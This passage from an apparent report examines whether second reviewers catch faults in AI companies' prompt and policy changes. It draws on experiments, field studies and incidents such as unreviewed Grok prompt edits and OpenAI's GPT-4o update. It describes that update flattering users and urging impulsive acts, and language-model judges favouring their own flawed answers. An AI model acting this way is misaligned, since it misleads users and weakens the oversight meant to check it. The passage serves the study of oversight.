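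Players whose partners lied were more likely to lie themselves. Some first players reported a six in every round, which is practically impossible by luck. Of the second players paired with them, 68% claimed a match every time, compared with 26% of those with other partners. Lying also increased over the rounds. This is another reason to rotate reviewers, although the players were strangers who played for about an hour, and colleagues may develop better habits as well as worse ones.

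Two findings are more encouraging. Groups scored about 47% in laboratories but only 13% in experiments outside them, perhaps because people who sign up for laboratory studies want the money more. They also scored about 17 points lower when their lies hurt other participants or a charity instead of only the experimenter's budget. The second finding is relevant because a bad safety policy mostly hurts people outside the company, although harm to outsiders did not deter participants in Munich.

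The pooled analysis by Leib and colleagues found no clear effect of whether partners' pay was aligned, which seems to contradict the result with the flat €1. The original result still deserves some weight because Weisel and Shalvi varied the pay within a single task and replicated the difference with 80 people in Britain. The pooled analysis compares many tasks, and its "misaligned" category mixes flat pay with schemes in which both partners still gained from lying. It also left out every experiment that punished lying, so it applies more to approvals that nobody audits than to those that someone checks.

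### How many more errors a second checker finds

Most reviewers at AI companies are probably honest, and a more common worry is that they miss problems. Experiments on nurses are more useful for studying this, because a nurse who checks a drug dose gains nothing by letting an error through.

A randomised trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in two-hour simulations. The researchers planted errors among the doses, giving the nurses 640 chances to catch one. Each pair of nurses used single checking for some sets of medicines and independent double checking, in which both nurses check the same dose separately, for others. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7%.

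This is a real improvement, but much smaller than two independent checks should give. If one check misses 33.7% of errors, two independent checks should miss about 11% (0.337²) and catch about 89%. The second nurse achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, which is the shared blind spot the theory describes, and some nurses made less effort when they knew a colleague would check too.

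The researchers looked for that loss of effort by comparing how nurses did alone with how they did as the first of two checkers. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone. For these nurses, double checking did not significantly improve the share of errors caught, which was 73.0% with a single check and 67.0% with a double check. For experienced nurses, the share rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

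Perhaps the junior nurses relaxed more because they assumed that a colleague would know better. If so, a junior engineer's approval at an AI company might add little when a famous safety researcher is also reviewing.

Other research on nurses is less precise but broadly consistent. An earlier randomised simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), found that two nurses identified more errors than one but still missed many. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce error rates or harm. Most of its studies did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. Hospital observations cited in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* suggest that only about 1% of double checks are fully independent.

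Checking a dose is in one respect easier than judging a policy, because the nurse can compare the medicine with a written order. A reviewer deciding whether a weapons filter should block messages at 0.80 or 0.90 has no such order to check against. But policy reviewers can take a day over a decision and run new tests, while nurses have a whole ward of patients to treat.

The instructions a reviewer gets can matter more than whether there is a second reviewer. In a simulation listed in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, second nurses worked from a checklist, and some cases had a planted error in which the medicine was meant for another patient. The nurses caught 80% of these errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers and 15% when it didn't.

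Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found something similar in software, in *Less is More* (2022). They asked 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review code that contained a security flaw. Telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the flaw. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the code change, brought no significant further improvement. The nurses' checklist probably worked because it named a step they would otherwise have skipped, whereas the developers already knew what to look for once someone had mentioned security.

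This suggests that a review form for system prompts would work better with a specific question than with a box marked "safety reviewed". A reviewer of the word limit in Claude Code might have thought harder if the form had asked which tasks need long answers. A form for a consumer chatbot could ask how the change affects a reply to someone who mentions suicide.

Seeing another reviewer's comments can also help, which complicates the advice to keep reviewers apart. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers review code, some with an earlier comment visible. When the comment pointed out an unusual kind of bug, developers were more likely to find another bug of that kind and no less likely to find bugs of other kinds. A company could get the benefits of both separate review and shared comments by having reviewers record their first verdicts separately,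 then read each other's comments before finishing.

Hiding the author's name is another way to make review more independent, since reviewers may go easy on a powerful colleague. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried this at Google on 5,217 code reviews by 300 engineers (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, 2021). Anonymity made reviewers think less about who had power over whom, but they could often guess the author, and it made it harder to talk problems through. Guessing would be easier on a prompt team, which is usually much smaller than Google's engineering staff.

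### Reviewers who must explain themselves

People filling in review records have to give reasons, on the assumption that this makes them think. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews many psychology experiments that tested this assumption. The effect depended on who asked for the reasons, what they wanted and when the decision-maker learned that reasons would be required.

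People tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, but once they have committed themselves, they look for arguments in favour of what they did. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger showed both effects in a 1989 experiment on political attitudes. Participants who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated views towards that person's. Those who did not know the audience's politics considered more sides of the question if they learned, before giving an opinion, that they would have to explain it. Those who learned this afterwards became more rigid and defensive.

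Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people know in advance that they will have to explain their decision to an audience whose view they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in its result.

Many approval procedures break some of these conditions. If Moreno, the biosecurity analyst in the earlier example, receives Hale's proposal with a note that the head of safeguards wants to ship it on Friday, she knows what her audience wants, and writing down her reasons may only make her better at defending approval. It would be better to send her the change and the test results without the note, and to tell her before she starts that an auditor will read her assessment.

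The auditor should then ask whether Moreno ran sensible tests, not just whether the filter later failed. Even a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a change that causes harm, and careless reviews usually cause none. If reviewers expect blame for every bad outcome, their safest course is to object to everything, and the approver will soon stop reading their objections.

These conditions come from laboratory judgements, often by students with little at stake. An engineer who writes dozens of assessments a month may stop noticing the audience.

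### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI company can also ask a language model to review a change, including a change that a model wrote. The reviewing model would be a very good second reviewer if its mistakes were independent of the author's, because it is cheap and quick and does not get tired.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also made similar errors, even when they came from different companies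 and had different architectures.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It shows that models fail in similar ways, but it doesn't measure how often a second model misses what the first one missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more useful measure, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent.

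Here is a simplified version with invented numbers (the full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer). Suppose that two models each judge 90% of proposed prompt changes correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right about 81% of changes and both wrong about 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Suppose they actually agree on 94%. Their similarity score is then

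(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67,

where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always agree. They disagree about 6% of changes, so each is wrong alone about 3%, and both are wrong about the remaining 7%. Independent models would both be wrong about only 1%. A company that saw two models with 90% accuracy agree on a change could easily feel much safer than it should.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain. Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model could learn more from a weaker one when the two knew different things. This result is about training, not reviewing, but it fits the theoretical point that a less skilled reviewer with different blind spots can be worth having.

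Models also tend to prefer their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to compare summaries of news articles. The models rated their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, the preference grew as the models got better at it. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the accuracy of the answers.

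Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the best one available. Chen, Wei and colleagues examined this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using tasks such as mathematics and programming where they could check which answers were correct. Stronger models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when a model's own answer was wrong, the model often preferred it anyway. Letting the model reason at length before its verdict reduced this problem.

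A reviewer matters most when the author is wrong. But if a model drafts a flawed instruction about medical advice and a copy of that model reviews it, the copy is likely to share the misunderstanding that caused the flaw, and may also favor the draft's style.

All these studies used models that companies have since replaced, and most measured answers to test questions or the quality of short texts. Their exact rates may not apply to a current model reviewing a filter setting. A company can measure its own rates by planting, say, 100 known faults in proposed changes and counting how many get past both the author's model and the reviewer's.

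### People who read the AI's review first

In another arrangement, a model reviews the change and a person approves it. This seems to provide two reviewers of very different kinds, but only if the person does more than read the model's report.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 experts to review programs, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review that a language model had written. The experts accepted most of the model's points as valid and concentrated on the parts of the code it had mentioned instead of searching elsewhere. With the model's help they reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

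The experts had some reason to trust the model's review, since most of its points were probably valid. But a list of problems also steers reviewers toward the places it names, so they can overlook a serious fault that the model missed. This differs from the experiment in which a colleague's comment helped developers find more bugs of the same kind, perhaps because a single comment feels less complete than a full review.

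As a simple precaution, the human reviewer can record an assessment before opening the model's. The company can then use the review record to see what each found and to count the faults that both missed.

### Whether a copy counts as a second reviewer

Running the same model twice can catch a slip that the first run made by chance, because the model's answers vary somewhat each time. A second run will not catch a fault that the model consistently misses. Giving the second copy more information may help more than simply running it again, as it may have done with the Claude Code bug. Different instructions may also help, if telling a model to look for reasons to reject a change works the way telling developers to focus on security did.

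A model from another company is a better reviewer than a copy, but the findings on large models suggest it is still far from independent. A person with relevant expertise who has not yet seen the model's review is probably better still, though slower and more expensive. People also share blind spots with models, especially if they rely on the same tests.

Using two models does not separate duties if one engineer controls both, even if the models' mistakes are completely independent. That engineer could rewrite the reviewing model's instructions or rerun the review until the change passed, without anyone else's agreement. The second model reduces unintentional errors, but someone other than the author still has to decide which model does the review, what information it gets and whether a failed review can block the change.

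## Field data from software, finance and hospitals

In an experiment, researchers plant the errors, so they know how many the reviewers missed. Studies of real software projects, accounts departments and hospital wards can count only the errors that someone later noticed. These studies also compare work that got more review with work that got less, and the reason some work got more review may also affect the number of errors. Their advantage is that they observe people doing their own jobs, under their own deadlines, for months or years.

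### Code review and later defects

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the parts of a program that got less review had more bugs after release. The researchers studied four releases from three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They divided the releases into about 3,060 components (folders of code) and counted the bugs that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review.

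Their first measure was the share of a component's changes that were reviewed. A higher share went with fewer bugs in all four releases, but the link was statistically significant in only two. In Qt 5.0, the model predicts at least one bug in a typical component if fewer than 60% of its changes were reviewed. The researchers rounded every fraction up, so "at least one bug" could mean a predicted average of 0.1 bugs.

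Their counts also allow a cruder comparison, between components in which every change had a review and all the others:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a bug | Other components with a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

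Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer bugs only in Qt 5.1. In the two smaller projects they did slightly worse, though the numbers are tiny and the comparison does not adjust for component size or how much each component had changed.

The results were stronger for how people reviewed. Looking only at fully reviewed components in Qt and ITK, McIntosh and colleagues measured the share of changes that nobody had discussed, the share that only the author had approved, and the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour. Components with more undiscussed changes had more bugs in all three releases. Self-approval was linked to more bugs only in Qt 5.0, where a component in which authors alone had approved at least 84% of changes could expect up to five extra bugs. Hasty review was linked to more bugs only in Qt 5.1. In a 2015 journal version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern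 Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues added that reviewers' expertise was also linked to quality.

Self-approval is the closest of these measures to the unreviewed-change rate, so this is relevant evidence for separating authors from approvers. But neglected code may get both less review and more bugs, which would weaken that evidence. For example, Qt's developers built much of one bug-prone subsystem in an experimental area with lax rules, and they rarely discussed changes to the components that kept old programs working. Both kinds of code might have had more bugs even with careful reviewers.

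Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on data from Google's Chrome browser in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). They could not confirm that review measures help explain later bugs. Models without those measures fitted the data as well or better. Many of the measures rise and fall together, so researchers have to discard some before fitting a model. The apparent effect of review depended on which ones were discarded, and it also changed from one release to the next. Past bugs, the size of a component and the number of people who had worked on it were more reliable guides. When Krutauz and colleagues discussed the result with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones do.

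They then mapped how all the measures related to one another and found no direct link between review and later bugs. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files that already had many bugs, and files with many past bugs went on to have more.

This weakens the 2014 claim considerably, but it does not show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, and Qt's developers reviewed 96% to 98% of theirs, so neither project provides much evidence about what happens without review. Past bugs may also partly result from earlier careless review. If so, a model that adjusts for past bugs understates the benefit of review.

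### Approval by people outside the team

In most of these projects the reviewer is a fellow developer. Some companies instead send changes to a board or a senior manager outside the team. In a 2019 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, approval by outside boards was associated with slower delivery and no lower rate of failed changes, while review by colleagues was associated with better results.

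The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own organisations, and the causation may run the other way, since a company that has just had an expensive failure or answers to a strict regulator has more reason to set up a board. Still, the result is plausible. A board that meets once a week and sees only a summary of each change knows much less about it than the engineer who wrote it, and the wait encourages engineers to bundle changes into releases too large to review properly.

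The main problem with applying the survey to AI safety policies is that its failure rate counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 500 cause ordinary faults such as a crash, and one weakens a filter enough to give someone real help making a nerve agent. A board that caught only that one change would lower the failure rate from 5.01% to 5.00%. No survey could detect the difference, although preventing that one failure might have justified all the delay the board caused. The finding is a good argument against sending routine prompt edits to a committee, but it is very weak evidence against reviewing the release of a model that might help to make weapons.

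### What fraud cases reveal about missing controls

Separation of duties began in finance, which also has the largest collection of cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigators most often named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that allowed the fraud (33% of cases), followed by override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). They named a lack of independent checks or audits in another 4%.

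"Override" here seems to cover more than a manager openly overruling a reviewer, and probably includes what AI companies would call a bypass. Investigators blamed it in 20% of frauds by ordinary employees and 20% of frauds by owners or executives. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with about $50,000 and 8 months for an employee. Executives' greater access to money explains part of the gap, but they are also harder for a subordinate to question.

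Two or more people worked together in 49% of the fraud cases ACFE studied. The median loss was $55,000 for one person, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that groups are better at getting around controls. Bigger thefts may also need more people, or only big thefts may be worth sharing.

ACFE's data contain only frauds that happened and that somebody discovered, so we can't conclude from the 49% that requiring two people doesn't work. Suppose 100 employees would steal alone and 50 groups would steal together. If a two-person rule stops 60 of the individuals and none of the groups, 90 frauds remain and 56% of them involve collusion. The rule has prevented 40% of all frauds, but someone who saw only the remaining cases might think it had failed.

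It is more useful to compare victims that had a given control with victims that did not. The typical fraud lasted 10 months at victims with management review and 18 months at those without it, and the median loss was 55% lower with review, according to the accounting firm Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Job rotation or compulsory holidays were associated with 49% lower losses and with frauds that lasted 8 months instead of 12. External audits of the accounts, which staff can anticipate, were associated with a smaller difference in duration (12 months instead of 15) than surprise audits were (8 instead of 16).

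Job rotation is particularly relevant because it makes a second person do the first one's work, which breaks up any arrangement between a wrongdoer and a friendly checker. ACFE's investigators also noticed that 12% of the culprits had "control issues" or were unwilling to share their duties. Only 27% of the victim organisations rotated jobs or required holidays, and those that did were probably better run in other ways too. Every control was more common in larger organisations. For example, 79% of those with at least 100 employees had management review, against 41% of smaller ones. The figures therefore can't isolate the effect of one control from the effects of the others or of good management in general.

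Fraud is also an imperfect model for safety policy, because a thief knows about the theft and hides it, while an engineer who ships a harmful system prompt usually believes it is fine. Separation of duties works against theft mostly by adding a second person who won't take part, but a second person helps with the engineer's mistake only if they can recognize it.

### Double checks on hospital wards

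Hospitals are a closer comparison because nurses who check each other's medicines are mostly looking for honest mistakes. The systematic review mentioned in the last section, by Koyama and colleagues (2020), found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. Later writers sometimes make a stronger claim than the review supports. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, for instance, cites it as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, "is not an effective intervention".

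The individual studies point towards a modest benefit. An older comparison, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes as a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is 29% fewer errors, but the researchers doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered to patients. The difference amounts to one error prevented for about every 1,160 medicines. If the second check took a nurse one minute, preventing one error would take about 19 hours of nursing time, which might be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for vitamin tablets.

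*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar effect on missed doses. Double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk, though 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions still had a missed dose. A ward with time to double check may also have more staff, which would reduce missed doses even without double checking.

*Medical error in neonatal units* asked 89 Italian units for newborns about their rules and their errors. Of the units where a second person checked the preparation of every drug, 27% reported at least five errors a year, compared with 38% of units with no such check and 69% of units that checked only high-alert drugs, the ones most dangerous to get wrong. These figures seem to contradict the advice to save second checks for the riskiest decisions, but checking only high-alert drugs probably doesn't make a unit less safe than checking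 none. The survey counted errors per year, not per dose, so large units with sicker babies probably both gave more high-alert drugs and made more errors. Some units may also have introduced the rule because of past errors, and careful units may report more of their errors.

A bigger problem for all these comparisons is that the second check often barely happens. As the last section noted, observers in hospitals have classed only about 1% of double checks as fully independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists obstacles such as interruptions, heavy workloads, no available second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed form does not prove that anyone checked independently.

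Simulations show in more detail what people leave out. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid in a room full of planted hazards and completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any other step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 mistakes made before the nurses' double check could still have been stopped, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake.

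The 14 cases and the other 15 need different remedies. A checklist or a software block can stop people from skipping a step, but a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with "0.90" in a filter setting needs test results or a reason to expect a different number.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

Busy nurses skip checks, and AI coding tools are now making reviewers busier. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but review did not keep up:

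| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half. If the early-2025 total is scaled to 100, the shares in the table imply that pull requests with no human review rose from about 11 to 99, while those with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65. People were doing more real reviewing than before, but much more code was bypassing human review. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

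He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found them no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The measures are too coarse to show that the missing reviews were a waste of time. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the reviewers who used to reject changes have become more lenient or have been replaced. Developers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault, and the measures miss incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. These measures would miss more faults in safety policies, because a user who gets weapons advice through a weakened filter, unlike a customer whose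 software crashes, has every reason to keep quiet.

We can learn even less from the figures about how carefully people read. About half of all pull requests had a human approval without a comment, both before and after the change. Some of those reviewers may have studied the code and had no comments, but others may have approved it without reading it. By April 2026, about 79% of pull requests had no written comment from a human reviewer. For the Qt releases, McIntosh and colleagues' models predict at least two bugs in a component when more than 71% of its changes go undiscussed. If that link were causal and also held at the company, the company should have seen more faults. It apparently did not, which fits Krutauz and colleagues' doubts, although automated reviewers may have partly made up for the missing human discussion.

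Human review thinned for all code, whether people or AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers apparently did not go easier on changes because AI had written them. They had too much code of every kind to review, and by the end AI had written about 90% of it. These data come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and a public target that rewarded merging, so others may have managed the load better.

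AI developers face the same pressure. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is self-reported and does not show who reviewed the code or how closely. It also covers code in general, so it does not show how much of any system prompt or safety filter Claude wrote.

The most direct evidence on AI developers comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analysed repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the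 data by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people.

The rate was much lower for what the researchers call fleet operators, apparently developers who run many AI agents at once. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories. Humans had reviewed only about 50% of the same group's pull requests in early 2024, so some of these developers already worked with little review before they had agents. Human comments per line of code also declined. Repositories that outsiders can analyse may hold few of a company's safety rules, but an engineer who is used to merging an agent's code without another person's review may expect to do the same with a prompt.

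Unreviewed AI code is common in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may read a change without recording a review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI also closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Requiring a code owner's approval would prevent this.

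Not every study finds that reviewers pay less attention to AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents may have had smaller and better-defined tasks, which would explain the speed. After adjusting for size and author, He et al. found that AI-written changes took longer.

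### Comparing field data with experiments

The two kinds of evidence agree best on how much a second check adds. In the nurse simulation, double checks reduced missed errors by about a third. The older hospital comparison found 29% fewer errors, and the study of missed doses found 30% fewer. The match is partly luck, because the three studies count different things. But a company that adds a second reviewer would probably estimate the benefit more accurately by expecting a third fewer faults than by multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates together.

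They also agree that a second signature is weak protection against people who want to cooperate. Bribed officials in the Munich experiment completed more deals in pairs than alone, and about half of ACFE's frauds involved more than one person. The experiment provides more information because it could count failed deals, while ACFE's investigators never see employees who gave up after a colleague refused to take part.

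The studies disagree most clearly about whether review finds faults at all. Reviewers in experiments find some, but Krutauz and colleagues found no direct link between review and later bugs. The experiments are more convincing on this point because researchers who plant an error know it is there and can decide at random who looks for it. In real projects, managers send more reviewers to troublesome code, so heavy review and many bugs occur together even if every reviewer is useful. In Krutauz and colleagues' data, modules with more past bugs did tend to have more reviewers.

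Experiments probably overestimate how much people review in practice. Participants know that someone is watching, have only one task and usually finish it. On a hospital ward or in a software team, the more likely failure is that the second person skips most of the check or doesn't do it at all.

A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning half of its routine prompt edits to require one approval and the other half two, then comparing how many it later had to undo. If it normally had to undo 5% of edits, it would need about 2,250 in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a one-third drop. At 200 edits a month, that would take almost two years. The trial would still only measure ordinary mistakes, because a disaster that follows one edit in 10,000 would probably not occur during it.

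## Case reports from AI companies

No AI company appears to have published a trial like that, so outsiders have to learn from incidents, which can show how review fails inside these companies but not how often. For each incident, the useful questions are who wrote the change, who should have reviewed it, what happened, what record existed, and what the company did differently afterwards.

These sources vary in reliability. A company that admits a mistake has little reason to invent it, though it may leave out the worst part. Newspapers often rely on former employees, who may know only what colleagues told them. When a state sues a company, its complaint gives one side of the case, and no judge has yet tested the claims.

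### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new line in its system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said Musk was not involved and that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

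Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. Users would probably have taken much longer to find a hidden instruction, but this makes the public the reviewer, and the public can only object after the change is live. He did not say whether any rule required the employee to ask, so the employee may have bypassed a required review, or xAI may never have required one. He blamed the employee, who had come from OpenAI, for not having "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", but culture alone would be a weak safeguard against a new employee changing the live prompt.

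In the second, worse incident, on May 14, 2025, Grok spent several hours answering questions about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. After more than a day without answering reporters, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI did not name the person or say how they had got around the review.

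This incident was clearly a bypass, because xAI said that a review process existed. It also suggests that the software did not enforce the process, or that the person could turn enforcement off, as administrators can on GitHub. xAI must have had some record of the change, since it could give the time to within minutes. Platformer reports that someone deleted many of Grok's replies within hours, so outsiders had to rely on screenshots and news reports.

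xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in posts on X. In an apology on July 12, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its instructions. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and restored instructions that the company had stopped using. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering,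 which could lead it to echo extremists. The update was active for about 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

If xAI's explanation is right, the July incident is a fairly good test of the May remedies. The company had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but this time the harmful text came in through other code. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed that update. Any reviewer might have seen only a harmless-looking change to a program, with no change to the prompt.

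If the published prompt did not contain the old instructions, publishing it could not have revealed them either. Publication did let outsiders read and criticise a related line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, but they could not block it. xAI had added the line a day or two before the posts and removed it after they appeared. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot that afternoon. A faster monitoring team could have limited the damage but not prevented it.

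The company would have done better to review all the instructions that reached the model instead of one file. Comparing the running prompt with the last approved version would have exposed the new lines in both incidents, whether the cause was a rogue employee, as in May, or a careless update, as xAI says happened in July.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though its reviewers had raised a concern. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

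On May 2, OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before release, the update had done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

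The test results were not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then relied on a test of whether users liked the result. Both would reward flattery. The theory of second reviewers describes the same problem, in which a colleague shares the first reviewer's blind spot, though here the second check was a user rating. Only the testers were in a position to notice that something people enjoyed might be bad for them, and their evidence was the easiest kind to dismiss in a meeting.

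OpenAI need not always obey its testers. They presumably often feel that something is slightly off, and most of those feelings may lead nowhere. In this case, the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, so the company could not simply have run one more test for it. But it could have delayed the update for a week while someone tried to find out what was bothering them, and delaying a change to a chatbot's personality for that long would have done very little harm.

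By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew the update had gone wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI did not say who approved Sunday's emergency change or whether anyone reviewed it afterwards.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. These changes give testers' concerns a formal place in the decision but do not give testers a veto, and OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a concern was serious enough to block a launch. Its account also does not name the people who made the April decision or anyone who argued against it.

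### A safety board and a test in India

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, reports a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing containing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did so without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out.

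Microsoft at first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. After the article came out, it confirmed that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them later. OpenAI responded to the article with a general statement that it was proud of its safety record.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand and would be weak evidence on its own. Microsoft's correction is much better evidence, because the company had good reason to stick to its denial. But the correction supports only part of Kokotajlo's account. It establishes that the tests came before the approval, but not what the board knew or whether it could have stopped a wider release.

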